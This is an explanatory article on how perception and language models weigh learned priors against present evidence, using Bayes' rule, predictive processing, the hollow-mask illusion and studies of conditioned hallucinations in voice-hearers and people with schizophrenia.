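# Weighing learned priors against present evidence in perception and language models

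## Prior knowledge, present evidence and the weight between them

Perception combines what the senses receive now with what the perceiver has learned to expect. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also draws on what it learned in training when it answers a question about a document, and the document may contradict that learning. In both cases, the prior is the probability that the perceiver or model assigns to each possibility before the present evidence arrives. Giving the prior too little weight makes it easy to accept errors in the evidence, such as a misprint in a timetable, while giving it too much can mean missing a real change to the schedule.

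### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has an exact answer to how an ideal reasoner should combine the two. Textbooks usually give it in probabilities. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, write it as p(s|O) = p(O|s) p(s) / p(O). The probability of a hypothesis s after an observation O equals the probability of the observation if the hypothesis holds, times the prior probability of the hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the observation. That last term is a nuisance, because computing it takes a sum over every possible hypothesis. It cancels if one writes the rule once for a claim and once for its denial, and divides the first by the second. What remains is the odds form:

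final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a mountain road closes on one night in a hundred. The road crew puts out a "closed" sign on 95 per cent of those nights, and on one open night in a thousand somebody forgets to take the sign in. The prior odds of a closure are 1 to 99, and the sign's likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. For a driver who sees the sign, the odds of a closure are therefore 950 to 99, or about 9.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 91 per cent. The driver should turn round, even though the road is nearly always open. The likelihood ratio depends on how the sign came to be there. It would be far smaller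 if local teenagers often put out such signs, and a document that someone may have planted is weaker evidence for the same reason.

### Two sources of different precision

Odds suit questions with a yes or no answer. Many perceptual questions ask for a quantity, such as a distance or a temperature. Let the prior be a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with its centre at m and variance v, and let a signal x scatter around the true value with variance s. Variance measures spread. Precision is its inverse, so a narrow curve is a precise one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate value θ after the signal is proportional to the product of two curves:

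exp(−(θ − m)² / 2v) × exp(−(x − θ)² / 2s)

The product peaks where the slope of the combined exponent is zero, that is, where (m − θ)/v + (x − θ)/s = 0. Solving for θ gives the precision-weighted average:

θ = (m/v + x/s) / (1/v + 1/s)

If someone expects it to be 10 degrees outside, with a variance of 4, and a good thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 16, the best estimate is (10/4 + 16/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 14.8 degrees. If a poor thermometer with a variance of 12 gives the same reading, the estimate drops to 11.5 degrees, solely because the instrument is less reliable.

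One can also write the formula as a correction, in which the estimate moves from the expectation toward the reading by a fraction of the 6-degree difference between them. That fraction is the precision of the signal divided by the sum of both precisions. With the good thermometer it is 0.8, so the estimate moves 4.8 degrees; with the poor one it is 0.25, so the estimate moves 1.5 degrees. An expectation, an error and a weight on the error are also the main parts of an influential theory of the brain.

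### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain predicts its own input and uses the errors to correct its predictions, weighting each error by its estimated precision. The older part of the theory, that perception is a kind of inference, is usually attributed to Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist whose *Handbook of Physiological Optics* appeared between 1856 and 1867. Ibn al-Haytham proposed it more than 800 years earlier, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on unconscious inference.

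In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture of 1878, Helmholtz described perceptual inference as a syllogism. The major premise is a long series of past experiences that the perceiver no longer remembers individually, and the minor premise is a new sense impression. By then Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference", but only because Schopenhauer's followers used it for an idea he thought obscure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example. If you touch a table with two fingers, with a grain of sand under each, you judge that there are two grains. If you put the two fingers together with a single grain between them, the sensations in the two nerves may be the same, but you judge that there is one grain because of what you know about the position of your fingers.

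In *Predictive Coding* (2022), Millidge, Seth and Buckley trace the modern theory from the retina to the cortex. In 1982 Srinivasan and colleagues proposed that cells in the retina transmit only the difference between a spot's brightness and the brightness predicted from its surroundings. David Mumford extended this idea to the whole cortex in 1992, proposing that connections down from higher areas carry templates and connections up carry whatever the best-fitting template doesn't account for. Rao and Ballard built a working network along these lines in 1999. From 2003 on, Karl Friston showed that the computations in such a network amount to approximate Bayesian inference. His version also added precision, which Rao and Ballard's lacked.

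The process runs as follows at any one level of the hierarchy.

1. The level holds an estimate of something in the world, such as the slant of an edge, and sends a prediction down to the level below.
2. The level below subtracts the prediction from its own activity. The remainder is the prediction error.
3. The error travels back up, multiplied by its precision.
4. The estimate shifts so as to reduce that error. A second error holds it back, namely its own departure from what the level above predicts.
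5. The shifting stops when the two weighted errors balance.

In the thermometer example, the two weighted errors balance at an estimate of 14.8. This is 1.2 below the reading, and a precision of 1 leaves that error at 1.2. It is 4.8 above the expectation, and a precision of one quarter reduces that error to 1.2 as well. So in this simplest case the network settles on the precision-weighted average without computing the formula. The same errors also change the connections between neurons, but more slowly, which is how the theory accounts for learning. Lower levels of the network handle fine detail, and higher levels handle objects and scenes. In the strict version of the theory, only errors travel upwards, not raw sensory data.

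Rao and Ballard's network drew attention because it explained why certain cells in the visual cortex fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they respond to, but stay quiet when the bar extends further. A simple bar detector could not do this because it receives no input from outside its patch. In the network, the level above predicts that the bar will continue, and the cell signals the error in that prediction. The cell therefore fires when the bar is short and stays quiet when it is long.

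Researchers still dispute how far real brains work this way, and the theory's account of precision is one of its weaknesses. Many writers equate precision with attention. Millidge and colleagues object that precision, as mathematically defined, tracks the actual variance of the input, whereas attention is drawn both to a strobe light, which has high variance, and to a still block of incongruous colour, which has low variance. Attention also shifts faster than the connections that are supposed to store precision could change. In the review *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues from several dozen laboratories report that researchers are still trying to establish which layers and cell types compute predictions and errors. A more critical review, *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* (2026), argues that signalling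 between sensory areas departs from the pattern the theory requires. If so, the claim that the cortex computes the weighted average by passing errors upwards would be wrong, but the mathematics of the average would still hold.

Every percept is a best estimate, and a misperception here means a false estimate that the perceptual process has settled on. It can occur even when the process is working properly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows a shadow on a man's trousers that looks like a stain because the visual system fails to connect it with the hammer beside him that casts it. Knowing the truth does not always correct a misperception. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length, and a hollow mask seen from the inside still appears to bulge outwards to someone who knows it is hollow. The prior at work in an illusion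 thus belongs to the visual system and may differ from what the person believes.

The Bayesian account is also limited because Bayes' rule ranks existing hypotheses but does not supply new ones. The encyclopedia's example is a picture in which a rectangle hides the middle of what could be one or two horses. People see a single, absurdly long horse, although no one has ever seen one in life. A prior drawn from experience with horses would hardly favour that interpretation, so some other rule, probably about contours that line up, must be overriding this prior.

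### What a language model stores and what it reads

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Training adjusts billions of stored numbers called weights, which are unrelated to the weight given to a prior. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from these numbers without outside help, such as the capital of France.

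No one can yet read a model's priors directly from its internals, so researchers usually estimate them by asking the model a question without giving it a document. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group could remove most of the MLP neurons it examined without much change in the model's predictions, although MLP neurons were commonly assumed to hold most of a model's factual knowledge. The group suspects that the attention layers, which pass information between words, also hold a good part of this knowledge.

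Context is the text or images that the model receives at the time of use, such as the question, the earlier conversation, documents and results from tools like a calculator. Software cuts the text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. In each layer of the network, attention adds some information from earlier positions to every position. The network then produces a probability for every possible next token. This calculation combines parametric knowledge, held in the network's fixed numbers, with the context that those numbers transform. The design includes no step that multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. An experimenter can work out from the answers how heavily the prior counted, but that figure describes the model's behaviour and is not a setting inside it.

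In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection such as the web or a company's files before the model answers, and adds the passages that best match the question to the context. This lets the model answer questions about recent events without new training. It also produces knowledge conflicts, in which the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another.

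Augenstein describes a test in which researchers gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. The passages shifted the models' answers more on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, such as who holds an office. A sensible reader would give way more easily on the changing facts, which are also the ones for which retrieval is most useful. Augenstein's group also found, using documents gathered for real fact-checking, that open conflicts are rare in search results and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. Experiments that plant a contradiction on every trial can therefore show how a model weighs its sources, but they are a poor guide to how often such conflicts arise in practice.

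### Two senses of prediction

Language models predict words, and on the theory above, brains predict their input. This similarity alone does not show that they work alike, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists three computations as common to both: predicting the next word before it arrives, registering surprise when it does, and representing words in context.

In predictive processing, every level computes errors during perception, and these errors change the current estimate. A language model's training, by contrast, computes an error at the output by comparing the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts weights throughout the network through backpropagation. When the trained model processes a document, ordinarily no such error is computed and no weights change. A surprising sentence passes through the same layers as a predictable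 one. Millidge and colleagues describe a mathematical link between the two, in which the learning steps of predictive coding come to match those of backpropagation under restrictive conditions, but this link concerns learning rather than how a trained model processes a document.

For a while, brain recordings seemed to give more direct evidence of a likeness between brains and language models. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) played a story to listeners and recorded their brain activity through implanted electrodes. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, to predict the activity at 160 of the electrodes. A word's embedding matched the activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, as if the brain already had the word ready.

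Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by running the same analysis with the sound of the speech in place of the brain recordings. The sound involves no prediction, yet the coming word's embedding matched it before the word began. The match was also better for predictable words, though not in every set of recordings. This happens because nearby words are related, so anyone who knows that a word is "Holmes" can guess that the one before it was "Sherlock". Removing repeated word pairs, a safeguard from the earlier work, did not eliminate the effect.

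The finding leaves open whether the brain predicts words, but it removes one of the more striking reasons for saying that it predicts them as a language model does. Other evidence points the same way. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that the representations that best predict future words match the brain less well than others in the same model. They think that language models fit brain data because the models pick up a wide variety of features of language. Even Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), who argue for predictive coding in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, propose that the brain predicts at several levels and timescales at once, while the models learn to predict nearby words. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the resemblance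 comes from a common aim or from two complex learners learning from the same material.

One can compare people with language models without settling any of this, because Bayes' rule gives the same standard for any system that combines an expectation with evidence.

### A wrong prior and a wrong weight

Two drivers reach the sign on the mountain road, and both drive on into the snow.

The first driver moved to the valley during a run of mild winters and thinks the road closes about one night in ten thousand, or more exactly, at prior odds of 1 to 9,801. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 950 gives odds of roughly ten to one that the road is open. The driver reasoned correctly and gave the prior its proper weight, but the prior was wrong.

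The second driver has lived there for twenty years and knows perfectly well that the road closes one night in a hundred. This driver sees the sign, thinks "but it's always open", and lets a sound expectation count for more than it should. A small change to Bayes' rule captures the fault:

final odds = (prior odds)ʷ × likelihood ratio

The exponent w is the prior weight, which is 1 for an ideal reasoner. The prior counts for too little if w is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. If the second driver's prior weight is 2, the odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9,801, and the final odds equal the first driver's.

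Two different errors can also produce the same numerical estimate. Someone who mistakes the good thermometer for the poor one will estimate 11.5 degrees when the best estimate is 14.8. Someone who judges the thermometer correctly but had expected −6.5 degrees will also estimate 11.5. In predictive processing terms, the first person has a wrong precision and the second has a wrong prediction.

The two faults need different remedies, since the road crew's records would correct the first driver but not the second, who already knows them. A single answer can't show which fault a driver has, so one has to vary the prior and compare the answers. If both drivers are told the true closure rates of several unfamiliar roads and shown a sign on each, the first will judge every road correctly. The second will be right about a road that closes every other night, because squaring even odds leaves them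 even, but will make larger errors as the odds become more lopsided.

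## The hollow mask: knowledge of faces against depth cues

The hollow-mask illusion occurs when someone looks at the inside of a face mask from a few steps away and sees an ordinary face that bulges outwards. The nose seems to stick out although it points away from the viewer, and the face seems to turn and follow anyone who walks past. A viewer with both eyes open receives depth cues that the mask is hollow, but past experience of faces favours seeing it as bulging outwards. An experimenter can strengthen or weaken either influence.

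### When the mask flips

People see that the mask is hollow when they are close enough to it. Hill and Bruce (1993), in *Independent Effects of Lighting, Orientation, and Stereopsis on the Hollow-Face Illusion*, measured the illusion by having participants walk backwards until it appeared or forwards until it vanished. The closer a viewer can come before the illusion vanishes, the stronger it is. It is stronger when the mask is upright, when the viewer closes one eye, and when the light seems to come from above. For the light to seem to come from above, the lamp must be below the mask, because the shading in a hollow lit from below resembles that on a bulge lit from above.

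Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, had 20 students do the same with a large white plastic mask in a dark room. All of them saw the illusion. On some trials they wore opaque glasses with pinholes in them. An eye normally focuses at one distance, so nearer and farther things look blurred, and that blur is a possible cue to depth. Pinholes remove the cue by keeping nearly everything sharp. In a follow-up with 12 people, the mask flipped at an average of 1.52 metres without glasses and 1.07 metres with pinholes. Tinted glasses that blocked as much light made no significant difference, so dimness didn't explain the pinholes' effect. Closing one eye reduced the flip distance from 1.47 metres to 1.17, averaged over all the glasses. Hill, Palmisano and Matthews report in *Refractive error and monocular viewing strengthen the hollow-face illusion*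 that a blurring lens strengthens the illusion about as much as closing one eye does.

The illusion also affects reaching and eye movements. In *Hollow face illusion affects distance tasks* (2005), participants either gave a verbal estimate of the distance to the mask's nose or cheek or reached out quickly to touch it, and the illusion was about as large in both tasks. In *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?* (2012), Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta asked people to fixate the tip of the nose on virtual masks. With a hollow mask, the eyes converged towards the nose's apparent position, but later than with a normal mask and only about half as far. The depth cues evidently still had some influence while the person saw a bulging face.

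### A strong prior against weaker cues

Suppose that for every hollow face a person comes across, 10,000 bulge outwards. The prior odds of a bulge are then 10,000 to 1. Suppose also that, at three metres, the depth cues from a hollow mask are 200 times more probable if the object is hollow than if it bulges. The likelihood ratio for a bulge is 1/200, and the final odds are

10,000 × 1/200 = 50 to 1 in favour of a bulge.

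At half a metre, the depth cues might be a million times more probable if the object is hollow than if it is convex. The odds would then be 100 to 1 that it is hollow, and the illusion would disappear.

These numbers are invented, but geometry explains why distance matters so much. The difference in depth between the two eyes' views, measured as an angle, is roughly

(distance between the eyes × depth of the mask) / (viewing distance)²

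For eyes 6.3 centimetres apart and a mask 10 centimetres deep, the binocular disparity is about 22 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) at one metre but only 2.4, about a ninth as much, at three metres.

The viewer settles on either a bulging face or a hollow one, rather than a blend. A precision-weighted average of the two would be a flatter face, which people don't seem to see. Alves, Cesari Quaglia and colleagues (2014), in *Percepção monocular da profundidade ou relevo na ilusão da máscara côncava*, offered "flat" as one of five answers, and nobody chose it in 130 judgements.

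It is harder to say whether the depth cues receive their proper weight. On a standard test, the median participant in Koessler and Hill's experiment could detect a difference of 40 seconds of arc between the two eyes' views. The 10-centimetre mask, seen from three metres, produces a difference of about 144 seconds. If people could use that difference as well on a mask as on the test, the evidence that the mask is hollow would be very strong, and only an even stronger prior or a low weight on the evidence could explain the illusion. Part of the explanation may be that a smooth white mask has few sharp contours for the eyes to match.

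### Faces, or anything that might bulge?

The psychologist Richard Gregory took the illusion as evidence of how strongly stored knowledge affects vision. The illusion could depend on knowledge of faces in particular or on a general tendency to see objects as convex, but it also occurs with objects other than faces. *The turn of the dice* describes a pair of hollow dice, made by the artist Patrick Hughes, that look like ordinary solid dice unless the viewer is very close. Even the hollow mould of a potato can look convex.

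But familiarity also strengthens the illusion. Hill and Johnston (2007) reported six experiments on this question in *The hollow-face illusion*. Turning a hollow mask upside down weakened the illusion, although the mask's depth stayed the same. Inverting other objects that have a usual way up had a similar effect. When a mask lay on its side, the illusion was stronger under light from the forehead than from the chin. On a computer-generated face, it took more random texture to destroy the illusion when the face had natural skin colouring. Reversing light and dark, as in a photographic negative, weakened the illusion without eliminating it. Hill and Johnston concluded that the illusion arises from a general preference for convex shapes when the image is ambiguous, and that a familiar object in its usual position and lighting greatly enhances it.

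In the example above, the prior odds of 10,000 to 1 might consist of 100 to 1 for objects in general, multiplied by another 100 for an upright face. Turning the mask upside down would remove much of the second factor. If it removed all of it, the odds at three metres would be 100 × 1/200, or 2 to 1 in favour of a hollow. Further away, where the depth cues are weaker, the prior for objects in general could still outweigh them.

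The general preference may also develop earlier. In *Six month old infants perception of the hollow face illusion*, babies reached for a hollow object that wasn't a face as though it were convex. They did the same with a face-like mask, more often when one of their eyes was covered, but turning the mask upside down made no difference. This suggests that knowledge of faces does not yet contribute at six months, although reaching is a rough measure and could miss a small effect.

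### Schizophrenia

Several studies have found that people with schizophrenia, whose symptoms include delusions and hallucinations, see the illusion less often than healthy people. *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* (King, Hodgekins and colleagues, 2016) lists five such studies with healthy comparison groups: one each from teams led by Emrich, Schneider and Keane, and two from a team led by Dima. Alves and colleagues found no difference.

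| Study | People with schizophrenia | Healthy people | Illusion in the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emrich (1997) | 13 | 20 | Weaker |
| Schneider (2002) | 20 | 15 | Weaker one and three weeks after admission, but about the same a week before discharge |
| Dima (2009) | 13 | 16 | Weaker |
| Dima (2011) | 20 | 20 | Much weaker |
| Keane (2013) | 30 | 25 | Weaker, especially in those with more delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms |
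| Alves and colleagues | 36 | 29 | No significant difference in how often they saw a bulge |

An influential explanation is that learned expectations count for less in these patients. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites resistance to illusions as one of several findings that support this explanation. Dima's team looked for the cause in the brain with dynamic causal modelling, which compares models of how brain areas influence one another to find the one that best fits the recordings. In healthy people, hollow faces altered a connection running back from the intraparietal sulcus, in the parietal lobe, to the lateral occipital cortex, which helps recognise shapes. In the best-fitting model for patients, hollow faces altered a forward connection to the lateral occipital cortex from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach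 the cortex. King and colleagues take this as evidence of weaker top-down control. But the groups were small, and the difference in brain activity might be a result of seeing the face as hollow rather than the cause.

Even if the patients' brains weigh the prior and the cue differently, the illusion cannot show which weight has changed. With the earlier odds of 10,000 to 1 and the cue of 1/200, a prior weight of 0.5 shrinks the prior odds to 100 to 1 and makes the final odds 2 to 1 for a hollow mask. If the prior keeps its full weight but the patient's brain counts the same cue twice, the final odds are 10,000 × 1/40,000, or 4 to 1 for a hollow mask. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* describes a model of the second kind, in which sensory signals travel up to higher levels, come back down and are counted as new evidence.

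The result of Alves and colleagues fits either explanation better than it first appears to. Their participants looked at a small painted mask with one eye through a hole in a box, which removed the depth information that comes from using two eyes. Patients saw the mask as convex in 65 of 72 judgements (90 per cent), and healthy people in 56 of 58 (97 per cent). Even a weakened prior can still produce the illusion when there is so little evidence against it. If the remaining cues favoured a hollow face by only 20 to 1, a prior weight of 0.5 would still leave odds of 5 to 1 for a convex one. The patients did judge the face to stick out less, with an average of 5.4 centimetres compared with 6.2 for healthy people.

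Other explanations do not involve priors. King and colleagues point out that antipsychotic drugs may affect how people see illusions, and that patients may differ in how convex a face must look before they call it convex. Poor concentration is a less likely explanation, since the patients answered more accurately than healthy people did. Faces may also upset some patients, and *Hughes's Reverspectives* recommends using painted scenes in reversed perspective instead. It is also unclear how specific the effect is to these patients. *Seeing more clearly through psychosis* (Keane, Silverstein and colleagues, 2016) found that people with bipolar disorder see such illusions normally, but *State anxiety influences P300 and P600 event-related potentials over parietal regions* cites evidence that people with anxiety also see the hollow-mask illusion less.

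The biggest problem for this explanation is that a general weakening of priors should reduce many illusions at once, but the findings are mixed. Grzeczkowski et al. (2018), in *Is the perception of illusions abnormal in schizophrenia*, note that several studies found a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion in patients, while others found no significant difference for illusory squares. If priors are involved in all of these illusions, they cannot have the same weight throughout vision. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that the weight may vary between the senses and between levels of processing, which fits the mixed results but makes the theory harder to test.

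### Knowing that the mask is hollow

One objection to the Bayesian explanation is that the viewer usually knows the mask is hollow. Before Koessler and Hill's experiment began, participants viewed the mask from different distances and learned to tell when it changed from a face to a hollow. They still saw a face when they stepped back. Suppose a viewer is 99.9 per cent sure that the mask is hollow. If that belief served as the prior, the odds of a bulge would start at 1 to 999 and the depth cues would lower them further, so the illusion should never appear.

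The usual reply is that the prior belongs to the visual system itself, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, so perception is to some extent insulated from belief. It can't be completely insulated, because familiar colouring and orientation affect the illusion, and people must have learned at least some of what they know about faces. But the new knowledge that this particular face is a mask seems unable to change what they see.

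If a prior need not match anything a person believes, a theorist could invent one to explain any illusion, so any proposed prior needs an independent test. One test is to turn the mask upside down. A prior that came partly from upright faces should then lose strength, and the illusion does weaken.

### The size-weight illusion

A different objection comes from the size-weight illusion, which the French physician Augustin Charpentier described in 1891. If two boxes weigh the same but one is larger, the smaller box feels heavier.

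When someone lifts two boxes of equal weight but different size, the perceived weights move away from what the person expected, whereas averaging expectation with sensation would move them toward it. Suppose both boxes weigh 450 grams, but the person expects the large one to weigh 600 and the small one 300. If expectation and sensation counted equally, the large box would feel like 525 grams and the small one like 375.

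Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner showed in 2000 that people who lift the boxes repeatedly soon learn to use the right force for each, but the illusion remains. This counts against the idea that the illusion comes from surprise when the lifter pulls too hard on the large box and too gently on the small one. Lifting force and judged weight therefore seem to depend on different expectations.

Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams offered a Bayesian reply in 2016. In their model, the brain also estimates which box is denser, starting from the fact that smaller objects are often denser than larger ones. Equal weights in boxes of different sizes support the conclusion that the smaller box is denser, which raises the estimate of its weight. Learning seems to be involved. Flanagan and other colleagues had people spend days lifting objects whose weight decreased with size, and the illusion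 shrank and eventually reversed. Still, the model keeps Bayesian inference by giving up the simple average, and it had to add density to explain an effect that psychologists had known about for more than a century.

### The price of seeing the mask correctly

The hollow-mask illusion doesn't need such a repair, and the percept may be wrong even when the prior and its weight are right. In the earlier example, a viewer who saw every face as convex would make one mistake in 10,001. Now suppose that at three metres a depth signal indicates "hollow" for every hollow mask, but also for one ordinary face in 200. A viewer who always followed the signal would see the mask correctly but would see 50 ordinary faces as hollow. Seeing every face as convex is the better rule in everyday life, though it would fail half the time in a laboratory where half the faces were hollow masks.

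## Conditioned hallucinations: hearing a tone that was not played

Unlike the hollow-mask illusion, in which people misinterpret a real object, a hallucination is a perception without any matching stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Experimenters can induce a simple version in many healthy people by repeatedly presenting a picture with a faint sound, then showing the picture alone. If a participant still reports the sound, psychologists call this a conditioned hallucination, after Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell that had preceded food.

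The method goes back to the first half of the twentieth century, and its results have varied widely. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an early study in which no participants hallucinated and a later one in which up to 95 per cent did so at least once. One experimenter told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen correctly, and reported more hallucinations than were found in a similar study without the threat. Fry and colleagues point out that the threat may have changed what people saw or only what they were willing to report. The same doubt applies to much of the later work.

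### The checkerboard and the tone

In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested 59 people in four groups, which they chose so they could study hearing voices and having a psychotic illness separately.

| | Hear voices | Do not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosis | 15 | 15 |

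The voice-hearers without a diagnosis heard voices every day and attributed them to supernatural causes. Some were psychics (Berdik, 2025, *When People Hear Voices, But Only When They Want To*). If they resemble the patients who hear voices, illness and its treatment are unlikely to explain the resemblance.

The experiment ran as follows.

1. Each participant listened for a 1,000-hertz tone in white noise while the researchers worked out how loud it had to be for that person to detect it 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.
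2. In a brain scanner, the participant then saw a checkerboard on every trial. At first, a tone at the 75 per cent level usually came with it.
3. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, fainter tones and trials with only noise gradually took the place of the louder tones.
4. On each trial the participant pressed a button to answer whether there had been a tone, and held it down longer the more confident they felt.

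All four groups reported tones on trials that had none. According to Berdik, the voice-hearers did so on up to 35 per cent of these trials and the others on 5 to 10 per cent, and having a diagnosis made no difference. Voice-hearers were also 25 to 30 per cent more confident in these reports, according to PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That’s Teaching Scientists About Perception*. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or at its faintest, and all detected the loudest tones about equally often.

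### Estimating the weight from the answers

To find out why the groups differed, Powers and colleagues fitted a model of learning, the hierarchical Gaussian filter, to each person's answers. It tracks three beliefs: whether there is a tone on this trial, how strongly the checkerboard predicts a tone, and how quickly that link is changing. A parameter called ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how much the expectation counts relative to the sound. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted average:

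belief in a tone = (ν × expectation + evidence) / (ν + 1)

A separate part of the model turns this belief into a "yes" or "no", with some randomness. The fitting procedure searches for the parameter values that best account for the participant's answers.

Suppose the evidence is 0 when there is no tone and 0.75 when the tone is loudest. The table compares two changes to a listener who expects a tone with probability 0.7 and has a ν of 1.

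| Listener | Belief when there is no tone | Belief at the loudest tone |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation 0.7, ν = 1 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Stronger expectation (0.9), ν = 1 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Expectation 0.7, heavier weight (ν = 3) | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The stronger expectation raises both beliefs equally. The heavier weight has a large effect when there is no tone but almost none at the loudest tone, where expectation and evidence already agree. The voice-hearers' answers look more like the last row, and their estimated ν was higher, with or without a diagnosis. Their estimated expectations of a tone were also stronger. By contrast, people with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to register that the link between checkerboard and tone was becoming less reliable.

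Del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues (2024), in *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts differ between those with hallucinations*, gave a similar task online to 66 people with synaesthesia, who might always see the letter A as red, for example. The synaesthetes said "yes" more often than other people at every loudness, whereas an earlier group of voice-hearers had done so only when there was no tone. In the model, stronger, longer-lasting expectations accounted for the synaesthetes' answers. There was no clear difference in ν, though the data could not rule one out. A general readiness to say "yes" could also have produced more reports at every loudness.

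The prior weight w, the exponent on the prior odds, is 1 for an ideal reasoner, but ν need not be. A ν of 1 means that expectation and sound count equally, and an ideal listener should rely more on expectation whenever it is more precise than the sound. These tones were deliberately faint, so the ideal ν may have been above 1. The higher ν therefore shows that voice-hearers relied on expectation more than other people did, but not that they relied on it too much.

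### The strong-prior argument

Powers and colleagues took their results as support for the strong-prior account of hallucinations. The argument has four premises.

1. Perception combines expectations with sensory evidence and weights each by its estimated precision.
2. A learned expectation can produce a real percept, and not just a report, when the stimulus is absent.
3. People who hallucinate give expectations too much weight relative to sensory evidence.
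4. The voices they hear in daily life arise in the same way.

If all four are true, hallucinations come from overweighted priors.

The premise that people weight information by its precision has good support, including from people with schizophrenia. In *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* (Rohe, Hesse and colleagues, 2024), 17 patients and 23 healthy people saw one to four flashes while hearing one to four beeps, and counted one or the other. People count beeps more precisely than flashes, so beeps should affect the count of flashes more than flashes affect the count of beeps. This happened in both groups, and people often saw two flashes when a single flash came with two beeps. The influence weakened when the numbers of flashes and beeps were far apart, which made a common source less likely. The researchers compared ten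 models, and the same one fitted both groups best.

Brain areas that respond to the tone were more active when participants reported a tone that was not played than when they correctly said there was none. Electrically stimulating the same region can make people hear voices. This is good evidence that participants experienced something like hearing rather than only reporting a tone, although vividly imagining a sound might also activate these areas.

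But the checkerboard appeared on every trial, so the experiment could not show how often the same people would have reported a tone without it. Gawęda and Moritz (2019), in *The role of expectancies and emotional load in false auditory perceptions*, compared trials with and without a cue, using spoken words. They asked 33 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 33 healthy people to listen for words in street noise, and 40 per cent of the trials had no word. Without a cue, the two groups reported absent words about equally often. Patients reported more of them than healthy people did if the word had first appeared on the screen, or if a video showed a man saying it. Patients also detected fewer of the words that were played. A general habit of saying "yes" explains neither result, though patients might still have been more likely to guess "yes" after a cue.

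In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) gave 447 people an online version of the tone task. Those more prone to hallucinations reported more absent tones and had a higher ν, the weight given to expectations, but the link was weak. One standard deviation more proneness went with only about an eighth of a standard deviation more ν. Rohe and colleagues found that their patients had a slightly narrower prior for the number of flashes or beeps. The difference was not significant after correction for the eight parameters tested (p rose from 0.026 to 0.21), and it disappeared when the researchers added six more patients with schizoaffective disorder. These patients were on medication and had few symptoms, however. In the tone experiment, too, people who heard voices had a higher ν, not patients in general.

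A more serious problem is that a high ν may come from weak sensory evidence rather than a strong expectation. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes how a person can hear a false voice either because a prior is too precise or because the silence that contradicts it gets too little weight. There is some evidence for noisier senses. Voice-hearers in the tone experiment were worse at telling tones from noise, and patients with more severe psychotic symptoms in Rohe and colleagues' study had noisier vision. If listeners have noisy hearing, they ought to rely more on expectation, and the fault would lie in their hearing rather than in the weight they give the prior.

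Confidence might distinguish strong priors from weak sensory evidence, since people who can hardly hear should be unsure of their answers. Fry and colleagues think the voice-hearers' high confidence favours strong priors. They add that it is not decisive, because a brain that counted an expectation a second time, as incoming evidence, could be confident even when it had heard very little.

People with more severe hallucinations in daily life reported hearing more tones that were not played in the experiment, which suggests that the two experiences have something in common. But voices usually come without an obvious trigger, and they say things. An expectation of sound does not explain why a voice is hostile, whose voice it is, or why some people can, as a medium told Powers at a psychic fair, start and stop their voices at will. According to Berdik, Powers's group is now colouring the checkerboard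 red or green to signal whether participants should suppress the tone or invite it. The researchers want to know whether people who control their voices do so from the top down or by giving more weight to incoming sound.

### Weak priors and inner speech

People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to some illusions, including the hollow mask, which suggests, by contrast, that their expectations carry too little weight. According to the weak-prior account, the brain predicts ordinary events poorly, so these events cause large prediction errors and the person experiences them as strange or significant.

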